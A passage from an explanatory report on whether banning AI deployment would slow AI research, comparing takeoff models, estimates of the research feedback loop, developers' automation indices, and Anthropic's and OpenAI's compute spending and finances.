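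A user who wanted to represent a deployment ban would therefore have to lower the path by hand. The effect would vary greatly between simulations. In a run where better taste alone keeps progress accelerating, a smaller supply of new chips would make little difference by the third stage. If the acceleration fizzles out, the same shortage could delay superintelligence by as long as it takes to buy the missing chips.

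With parameters set by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26 percent chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43 percent chance of doing so in less than three years. The remaining 57 percent covers slower takeoffs, in which a loss of funding has more time to affect the outcome.

Lifland then used his judgement to raise the chance of a takeoff in under three years from 43 to 60 percent. One of his main reasons was that AI would also automate hardware research, chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. Another was that developers with plenty of AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing power. A deployment ban would undermine the first reason, because AI that stays inside its developer can't run another company's chip factory. A forecaster who expected such a ban should therefore reverse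 part of the 17-point increase, even without changing the model.

The project uses revenue as separate evidence in its forecasts. In December 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, close to the size of today's world economy. The project gives this calculation some weight but prefers to forecast AI's abilities directly, partly because nobody knows how much revenue would indicate human-level AI.

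Revenue is a usable measure of AI ability only while developers are free to sell what they build. If a law banned new products, revenue would level off or fall while research continued, and AI would appear to have stopped improving. When the ban ended, several years of improvements could go on sale at once, making progress look faster than it was.

If internal use were banned, AI's coding and research taste would no longer speed up the developer's work as the model describes, and progress would again depend on human researchers and the supply of chips. How much this would slow progress depends on how much AI speeds up research, and the forecasters themselves are unsure about that. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, considers the model the best existing one on the subject, but he doesn't trust it very much for the date of automated coding and trusts it even less for the speed of takeoff.

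### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in February 2026, partly because he found the AI Futures Model too complex. It has 33 parameters, and by his account just one of them, which sets whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. His alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon. It consists of two equations:

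$$\dot{S} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\,S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E)\big)$$

The first is the semi-endogenous growth equation from earlier, with $S$ denoting algorithmic efficiency and $\alpha$ the exponent on human research labour. It adds computing power $C$ and the share $f$ of research tasks that AI does. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the research staff is effectively twice as large when AI does half of the tasks and 100 times as large when it does 99 percent.

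The second equation calculates $f$ from effective compute, $CS$. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1. $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and $v$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The two equations describe the whole research feedback loop, and neither has a term for customers.

Kwa made three deliberately conservative assumptions: that the time horizon doesn't grow faster than exponentially, that AI never takes over all research tasks however capable it becomes, and that no amount of work on automated tasks can make up for a shortage of work on the others. His one choice in the opposite direction was to let extra computing power substitute for labour more easily than the AI Futures Model does. He also left out superhuman research taste, so he presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not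 of how fast takeoff goes afterwards.

Even so, the summary gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99 percent of AI research, though Kwa gives mid-2032 further down. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work, calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses" and puts little weight on the exact date.

The model takes the growth of computing power and staff as inputs. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Growth then slows gradually from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058, which roughly copies the path in the AI Futures Model. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10 percent a year. A deployment ban could make either forecast too high by reducing the revenue developers have for chips and salaries, but the user would have to estimate by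 how much.

A hand calculation illustrates the effect of such a change. At the midpoint of Kwa's range, AI did 37.5 percent of research tasks in January 2026. With a middling value for $v$, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold for AI to do 99 percent. Kwa assumes that algorithms were improving fivefold a year at the time. Computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute was growing 2.6 × 5 = 13-fold, and at that pace the increase takes 5.7 years. If a ban slowed the growth of computing power to twofold a year, effective compute would grow tenfold a year and the increase would take 6.3 years, a delay of nearly eight months. The full model would give a longer delay, because a shortage of chips also slows the research that improves the algorithms.

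The first equation also gives the effect of a ban on internal use. With $\alpha$ = 0.2 and $\zeta$ = 0.7, which are near the middle of Kwa's ranges, having AI do half of the research tasks doubles the effective staff but raises research output only by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15 percent. At 99 percent automation, the factor is 100^0.2, or about 2.5. A ban would therefore cut research output by about 13 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second, with the same chips and staff. In the model, AI immediately does every research task it can, so the user would need to add a separate number for the share of tasks AI is allowed to do.

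These figures are low because Kwa gives computing power so much weight. In his simulations, growth in computing power raises research output more than growth in labour does, even though AI multiplies the labour many times over. If he is right, a deployment ban that seriously reduced a developer's chip purchases could slow research a good deal. He found that the median date depends mainly on the parameters $\beta$ and $v$. However, he gives only one path each for computing power and staff, so his published results don't show what a funding shortfall would do.

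Kwa believes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. The forecast therefore assumes that no law or other intervention slows research. Whether a deployment ban would break that assumption depends on whether the developer can keep paying for chips and staff without new sales.

### The three models compared

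To estimate the effect of a deployment ban, a model needs AI labour that does research and a budget that responds to lost sales. GATE has a responsive budget, but it belongs to a global planner rather than a company with customers. The AI Futures Model and METR's model have the AI labour. A user could add the budget effect to either of these two models by separately estimating how much investment a ban would discourage and entering a correspondingly lower path for computing power.

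| | GATE | AI Futures Model | METR's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a wider economy? | Yes, the whole world's | No | No |
| Does AI labour do AI research? | No, money buys research | Yes, first coding and then choosing experiments | Yes, a growing share of tasks that never reaches 100 percent |
| Does revenue fund computing power? | Indirectly: the planner pays for chips out of world output | No, the path comes from outside the loop | No, the path comes from outside the loop |
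| What would a deployment ban do by construction? | If permanent, end AI research; if temporary, probably slow it much less | Nothing, unless the user lowers the path of computing power | Nothing, unless the user lowers the path of computing power or staff |

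## How strong is the research feedback loop inside AI developers?

A law that restricts only deployment still lets a developer use its AI for research inside the company. How much progress continues under such a law depends on how much AI speeds up research. Extending the law to internal use would slow the developer's research by only about 9 percent if AI makes research 10 percent faster, but by two thirds if AI makes it three times as fast.

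The speed-up in AI research will keep growing by itself only if better AI adds to research faster than ideas get harder to find. Researchers have estimated the ratio of the first rate to the second several times, with some results above the threshold of 1 and others below it.

### When does progress keep accelerating?

In the semi-endogenous growth model from earlier, let $S$ be the efficiency of algorithms and $R$ the research effort. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of efficiency is

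$$g = \frac{\dot{S}}{S} = R^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much extra effort helps and $\beta$ how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $S$. Putting $S$ in place of $R$ gives

$$g = S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

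Growth gets faster as $S$ rises only if $\lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. If the ratio equals 1, efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate. Davidson put a roughly equivalent ratio at 1.25 for software, with 0.8 as the lowest value in his simulations.

With $\lambda$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.8, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is 1.25, and each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4, the third 9.1 and the tenth 3.4. Efficiency rises about 1,000-fold in 5.8 years. Under the equation, efficiency becomes infinite before the end of the eighth year, so in reality some factor it leaves out would have to slow growth before then.

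With $\lambda$ = 0.8 and $\beta$ = 1, the ratio is 0.8 and each doubling takes longer than the last. The first takes 12 months, the second 13.8, the third 15.8 and the tenth 42, so the same 1,000-fold gain takes 20 years. The developer adds no chips, staff or customers in either example.

Internal use matters even if the ratio is below 1. If automation suddenly multiplied a developer's research effort by ten, growth would jump about sixfold with $\lambda$ = 0.8 before it began to fade. A law against internal use would prevent that jump whether or not the acceleration could have sustained itself.

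### What could stall the loop?

AI researchers need chips to run on, and they also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose research effort depends on AI labour $N$ and on the computing power available for experiments $E$:

$$R = N^{a}E^{1-a}$$

If the developer has a fixed number of chips, $E$ stays where it is while $N$ grows with $S$. Research effort then grows only as fast as $S^a$, and the condition for acceleration becomes

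$$a\,\frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

If labour and experiments matter equally, $a$ is 0.5, and the ratio of 1.25 from the first example falls to about 0.63, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. For progress to accelerate, the ratio before this adjustment would have to be above 2.

Even this formula favours a strong feedback loop, because it assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing experiments. If testing each idea instead takes a fixed amount of computing power, extra AI researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use. Research effort then stops growing, and the growth rate falls with every gain in efficiency, however high $\lambda/\beta$ is.

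Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. At a value of 0, the two work only in fixed proportions. The formula above has a value of 1, and higher values mean easier replacement. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the value for AI developers from data on wages and research compute. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments near the scale of the largest models, the estimate dropped to about 0. Their data were limited, but the larger difficulty is that the two models use different definitions of an experiment. Clever AI can get a lot out of the existing chips if researchers can learn from small test runs, but not if only nearly full-sized runs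 are informative.

Cunningham and colleagues consider these findings inconclusive. They cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. Experiments are therefore a major expense, but the estimate doesn't show how many fewer of them better researchers would have needed. A direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Because this is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers instead ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

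The loop could also stall because AI improves only part of the training process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by 49.5%, so efficiency slightly less than doubles, and making that step even cheaper would save almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues expect this uneven progress to cause temporary "growth spurts". AI should help most where researchers can quickly check whether a change worked, such as when making a model cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of model.

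### Estimates of the ratio

Nobody can observe $\lambda$ or $\beta$ directly, but their ratio can be inferred from two growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, rising research effort must have exactly offset rising difficulty, so $\lambda/\beta$ equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a ratio of 1.

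Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, for a ratio of 1.07. Tadepalli also collects the earlier estimates:

| Evidence | Year | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency and developers' staff (Tadepalli) | 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
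| Computer vision | 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another team | 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Doubling times in several fields | 2025 | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The estimates also depend on which inputs are counted. Tadepalli measures research effort by staff alone, although developers were also adding chips quickly. If research effort, counting chips, grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, Tadepalli's efficiency figure would give a ratio of 0.84.

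The efficiency figure is even less certain. It pools four estimates. Using only the one based on the falling price of getting a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year and the ratio would be about 1.4. Using only the lowest, the ratio would be 0.1. That lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 that did not depend on scale.

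If that pattern holds, a developer that can't buy more chips will soon run out of algorithmic gains, and the shortage of computing power will limit training as well as experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that developers found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected more chips every year and looked for methods that would use them. In that case, a developer with a fixed supply would start looking for other methods.

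### What if people still do some of the research?

The ratio test assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli replaces it with two conditions for the period when people still do part of the work. The cost of running AI has to fall quickly enough, and AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

If AI gets cheaper without learning new tasks, the tasks that people must still do limit research output. At Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited AI labour on half of all research tasks raises output at most about sixfold, and on 90 percent of tasks at most about 370-fold. If AI instead learns new tasks without getting cheaper, the developer has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

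Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks. In METR's collection of 96 tasks, each doubling of the horizon puts about 60 percent of the remaining work within AI's reach. Subtracting the part of the trend that comes from larger training runs leaves a score of 3.45 for this condition, and any score above 1 meets it. The efficiency score in the table is 1.07. So the feedback loop is probably limited more by the cost of running AI than by how quickly AI takes over tasks, unless real research contains many more long or ill-defined tasks than METR's collection does.

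Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of a runaway acceleration, since the inputs are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty, and knowing it would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. The calculation also leaves out computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an acceleration even when both conditions hold. On the other hand, the calculation may understate the chance of an acceleration, because it counts AI with better research taste than any human only as an efficiency gain on existing tasks.

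### Code, tasks and research speed

It is easy to confuse the share of code that AI writes, the share of research tasks it does, and how much faster research goes as a result. Developers publish figures on how much of their work AI now does, and readers often mistake these figures for the research speed-up.

AI can write most of a team's code and still speed up its research only modestly. Suppose a research team spends 40 of every 100 working hours writing code, and AI takes over 80 percent of the coding. AI then does 32 percent of the team's work, saving 32 hours. Checking the AI's code takes the team 8 hours, so work that used to take 100 hours now takes 76, and the team is 1.32 times as productive. If labour and experiments matter equally and the team gets no more chips, research speeds up by a factor of the square root of 1.32, or about 15 percent.

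| Quantity | In the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 80% | Work other than coding, and whether the code is any use |
| Share of tasks done by AI | 32% | Time spent checking, and the supply of chips |
| Research speed-up | 1.15 times | Nothing, but it is hard to measure |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code has become the bottleneck. Programmers know this effect as Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps only until the next slowest step limits it. In a post, the safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of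 very low value.

Counting lines of code has the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite its figure that the code each engineer adds per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Nobody at Anthropic has claimed on that basis that research sped up eightfold.

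The share of tasks that AI automates is closer to the input a takeoff model uses. For METR's simpler model, Kwa guesses that this share is 25 to 50 percent in January 2026. People would then get through their work 1.33 to 2 times as fast, though research would speed up by less.

### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any person involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

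Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. By August, more than 90 percent of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

Tadepalli reports that Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, rated how far AI had automated each one, and weighted the ratings by staff time. Anthropic published totals but not the categories or individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them or use them in a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky.

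The rise from 1 to 26 percent may also make the change look more sudden than it was. A category counts only when it moves from AL3 to AL4, so if many categories were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across. If the tasks in the 26 percent took no human time and nothing else changed, staff would be 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as productive. Supervision reduces the actual gain from those tasks, but AI also helps with AL3 work, which the 26 percent leaves out. The index therefore can't measure how much AI speeds up research, although repeating it with the same method would show whether AI's role is still growing.

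The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

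By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. The median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents at OpenAI's customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all day and fails counts as much as one that succeeds.

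OpenAI's success rates are more informative. They rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. High-level planning remained a minimal part of agents' output.

Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power had grown a lot over the same period, so agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects these figures to rise faster than the overall pace of research, and thinks computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

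### From faster staff to faster research

In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers METR surveyed put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-assessments, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold one is very likely too high.

Even if Anthropic's observed productivity gain of about fourfold is accurate, the company estimated that doubling its overall progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough.

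The disagreement is about how much of research is labour. If research speed is labour productivity raised to some power, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19 and Redwood's about 0.43. A fourfold gain in productivity would then make research 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast by Redwood's. Taking AI away from the researchers would then cut their pace by 23 percent and 45 percent, respectively. Kwa's middle value of 0.2 is close to Anthropic's, but he applies it to adding researchers, which usually helps less than making each one faster.

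Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether each improvement in AI helps research enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. With $\lambda/\beta$ at 1, tripling efficiency again in the same time takes three times the research effort, so the 7-point gain has to triple that effort, or raise it by roughly 15 percent for each point.

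The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point was worth about 9 percent. A gain of 15 percent a point would have required a roughly tenfold rise. Using the gains in METR's survey instead would lower the figure to between 2 and 4 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

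Their 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the benefit of each point is rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those four raised it by 19 percent, which is already above the threshold. OpenAI's use of agents grew very unevenly. In the six months to July 2026, the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding increased 100-fold. Two of the nine economists who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

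Outside tests could avoid relying on developers' accounts of themselves, but few exist, and they cover narrow problems. METR gave six AI models a task from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the AI models started from a record set in March 2026, could each spend up to $10,000, and made only small further gains. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent of improvement and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. New gains are hard to find in a heavily optimised program, so AI might do better on a developer's less polished code.

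Results on more open-ended work are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers. They also cite a study of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in judgement and execution. In developers' own tests, AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but it often fails at complex debugging. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Its models from 2025 made the better choice 50 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

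## Can slowing deployment also slow research, or speed it up?

AI can keep improving AI without customers, but someone has to pay for the chips. A ban on deployment ends a developer's sales, which fund some of those chips. It also frees the chips that were serving customers, cuts off what the developer learns from users, and changes which projects are worth pursuing. Some of these effects slow research and others speed it up, and some take much longer than others to appear.

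The effect on research depends heavily on how much the law forbids. A sales ban would stop a developer from serving customers at all. A release ban, such as the one-year wait in the opening example, would keep new models off the market but let the developer keep selling its old ones.

### How much research do customers pay for?

In early 2025, Anthropic's customers paid for almost none of its research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the IPO prospectus how much revenue the company kept after the costs of serving customers, marketing and paying the partners that resell its models. In the first half of 2025, it kept 2 percent, about $23 million, and spent at least $1.2 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use. A year later, it kept 66 percent of a much larger revenue, about $10.8 billion, and spent at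 least $5.9 billion on computing power for the same uses.

A sales ban would have taken almost nothing directly from Anthropic's research budget in early 2025. By 2026, it would have removed more money than the company spent on research compute.

Even so, Anthropic had little money to spare. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, but the share spent on computing power rose from 48 to 58 percent, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. About half of the third-quarter bill went on short-term contracts, which cost far more than long ones. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

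Anthropic also has a lot of investors' money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) adds that Anthropic expected another $84.6 billion, after fees, from its November listing and a private share sale. The same article reports that Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027.

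With no sales at all, Anthropic could pay these bills until early 2029. Its cash and the listing would provide about $216 billion, of which $146 billion would remain after the first year's bills of $70.7 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, so the remaining money would last another 17 months. Without the listing, the money would run out in the spring of 2028. These dates don't account for salaries and smaller contracts. From early 2027, either side can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. Cancelling it would save Anthropic about $37 billion a year and make the money last longer, but the company would lose the chips.

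OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it filed confidentially for its own listing, which it has since postponed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, so revenue covered 38 percent of costs. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power alone in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times the 2025 amount.

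The prospectus figures are more reliable because they come from Anthropic itself, under securities law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* relies on unnamed people for the size of the company's data centres.

| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's spending on computing power, same quarter | $9.9 billion | Company filing |
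| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | $131.7 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, November 2026 | $900.9 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's data-centre capacity, 2026 | More than 3.5 gigawatts | Two unnamed people who know its plans |
| OpenAI's operating loss, 2025 | $20.92 billion | Audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified |
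| OpenAI's spending on computing power, 2026 | About $50 billion | Testimony by its president, Greg Brockman |

### What do investors and lenders expect?

Cash and listing proceeds would cover about a quarter of Anthropic's commitments. The rest has to come from future sales or from investors who expect those sales, and a ban could do the most damage to these two sources.

Dina describes how lenders already finance chips based on expected future business. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. A law that forbade Anthropic to sell AI would make default more likely, and lenders might then refuse to fund similar deals or charge more for them.

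Many of Anthropic's other suppliers also have to borrow before they can build. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or that one side may terminate. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that to fall due by September 2027. Some of these suppliers were struggling even while AI sales were booming. The analyst Patience notes that a contract of up to $44.6 billion with the data-centre company Nscale depends on money Nscale has yet to find, and that the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yield around 15 percent.

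Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks developers can't escape this dependence. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, he expects them to soon ask for sums equal to a sizeable part of a large country's output. He thinks nobody will provide that much money without seeing AI work at scale in the real economy, and that secret military or cyberwarfare projects would not be enough proof. Davidson's wake-up assumption is more favorable to developers, since it doesn't require any sales.

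*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. This is compatible with Leicht's view, because Anthropic reached its present position while its half-yearly revenue was growing 14-fold, and a sales ban would end that growth.

### Would a ban free chips for research?

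Chips take years to plan and build, so the number available next year is mostly fixed today. Leicht argues that while chips are scarce, "deployment and development trade off directly". If a new model is popular, its developer has to move chips from research to customers. Demand also raises the price of renting chips elsewhere, so the developer can't easily replace them. He concludes that fast progress partly limits itself, because serving each impressive model uses chips that could have helped to build the next one.

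A ban on deployment would reverse this mechanism if chips are scarce, as they are at Anthropic. The company wrote in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic limited free use and raised some prices because it lacked computing power. In a November 2026 survey that Patience cites, 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days.

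How many chips a deployment ban could free depends on how much of a developer's compute goes to serving customers. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running its models, $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading developer in 2027 will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments, 20 percent for generating training data and 5 to 10 percent for running AI systems that do research, leaving about 20 percent each for training and for outside customers.

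| Developer and period | Serving paying customers | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 31% | 69% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | At least 66% |
| Leading developer, 2027 (AI 2027's projection) | About 20% | About 80% |

These are mostly shares of spending, which may differ from shares of chips. Where the rows for Anthropic don't add up to 100, the difference is free use.

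If a sales ban had stopped both paid and free use of Claude in early 2026, research could have had up to 1.5 times as much computing power (1 / 0.66). Assuming that labour and experiments are equally important and that staffing stayed the same, research would have been up to 23 percent faster. The switch would have been fairly easy, because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool for all its work. However, the gain would come only once, because there would be no more chips to free after all customer use had stopped.

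A release ban would free far fewer chips for research. Customers would keep using the old models, so research would gain only the extra chips that a popular new model would have needed. It might not gain even those, because many customers are running into usage limits and Anthropic could use every spare chip to serve them the existing models.

The developer would also keep receiving new chips for some time after a ban. Anthropic bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that it has contracts it can't cancel, which require it to pay for computing power whether it uses it or not. A company in that position has a strong reason to use its idle chips for research.

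The first of two objections to Leicht's argument is that models get cheaper to run, so serving customers should take fewer chips over time. He replies that customers with important work want the best model, not the cheapest, and that growth in use can easily exceed the savings. If an AI agent works on tasks twice as long and people use it twice as often, it needs four times the computing power, while costs might fall by two-thirds in a year. Anthropic's figures partly support him. Its bill for serving customers more than doubled in a year, although the share of its computing power used to serve them fell.

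The other objection is that AI researchers might find better algorithms so quickly that chips hardly matter. Leicht doubts this, since many companies have good engineers and few make breakthroughs. But he accepts that readers who expect such an acceleration won't find his argument very persuasive. They would expect little speedup in research from freed chips and little slowdown from lost revenue.

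Leicht also gives a reason unrelated to chips why deployment could slow research. A company with a popular product needs marketing, legal and support staff, and managers for all of them, and he thinks this growth makes it worse at inventing things. A ban on deployment would limit that growth. He considers this the weakest of the effects he discusses and does not measure it.

### What do developers learn from users?

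Customers show a developer where its model fails. They correct the model's answers, give up on tasks it handles badly, and bring problems that no tester thought of. The developer can use these interactions to write new tests and, where its agreements with customers allow, to train models. A ban on deployment would cut off this data, and the loss of that data alone would slow progress.

The company accounts show what developers spend on chips, but not how much their models improve because of users, so the size of the effect is a matter of judgement. It probably varies a great deal between tasks. Improving a model that gives tax advice requires contact with people who have unusual tax problems. For a model that writes training code, developers can get much of the feedback from their own engineers, who use it all day and notice when an experiment breaks. OpenAI's research agents produce a large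 record of successes and failures on the work that matters for the research feedback loop.

Developers can also make data without users. Davidson points out in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that this is easier when checking an answer takes less effort than producing it. A program can test thousands of versions of a piece of code and keep those that pass, but no such test exists for whether a lawyer's letter will persuade a judge. Epoch AI lists synthetic data (data generated by AI) among the uses of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. *AI 2027* projects that generating synthetic data will use about as much compute in 2027 as serving all outside customers.

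Replacing users in this way would use some of the chips that a sales ban had freed. Under a release ban, the developer would still have users of its older models, who could show it what people want but not how the new model behaves when people use it. The developer would probably keep getting better at AI research almost as fast as before but fall behind at other work.

### Would a leading developer rather sell or improve its models?

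Davidson suggests that a leading developer may not want to sell its AI, although the argument so far has assumed that it does and that the law stops it. If the developer expects AI to speed up its research, it may use its best system to build a better one instead of deploying it in the economy. He expects this preference to last until the research feedback loop fizzles out. The developer might then release a superhuman system into the economy all at once, because deployment would be the only good use left for it.

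A deployment ban would change little for a developer that had already decided to put off deployment. But it would make research the best remaining use of staff and chips for a developer that would rather sell its AI.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 partly fits Davidson's idea. It turned away paying customers for lack of chips while using about two thirds of its computing power for training, research and internal use. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the business plan centres on AI that improves AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Its founders could probably stick to that plan even if other shareholders wanted quicker profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

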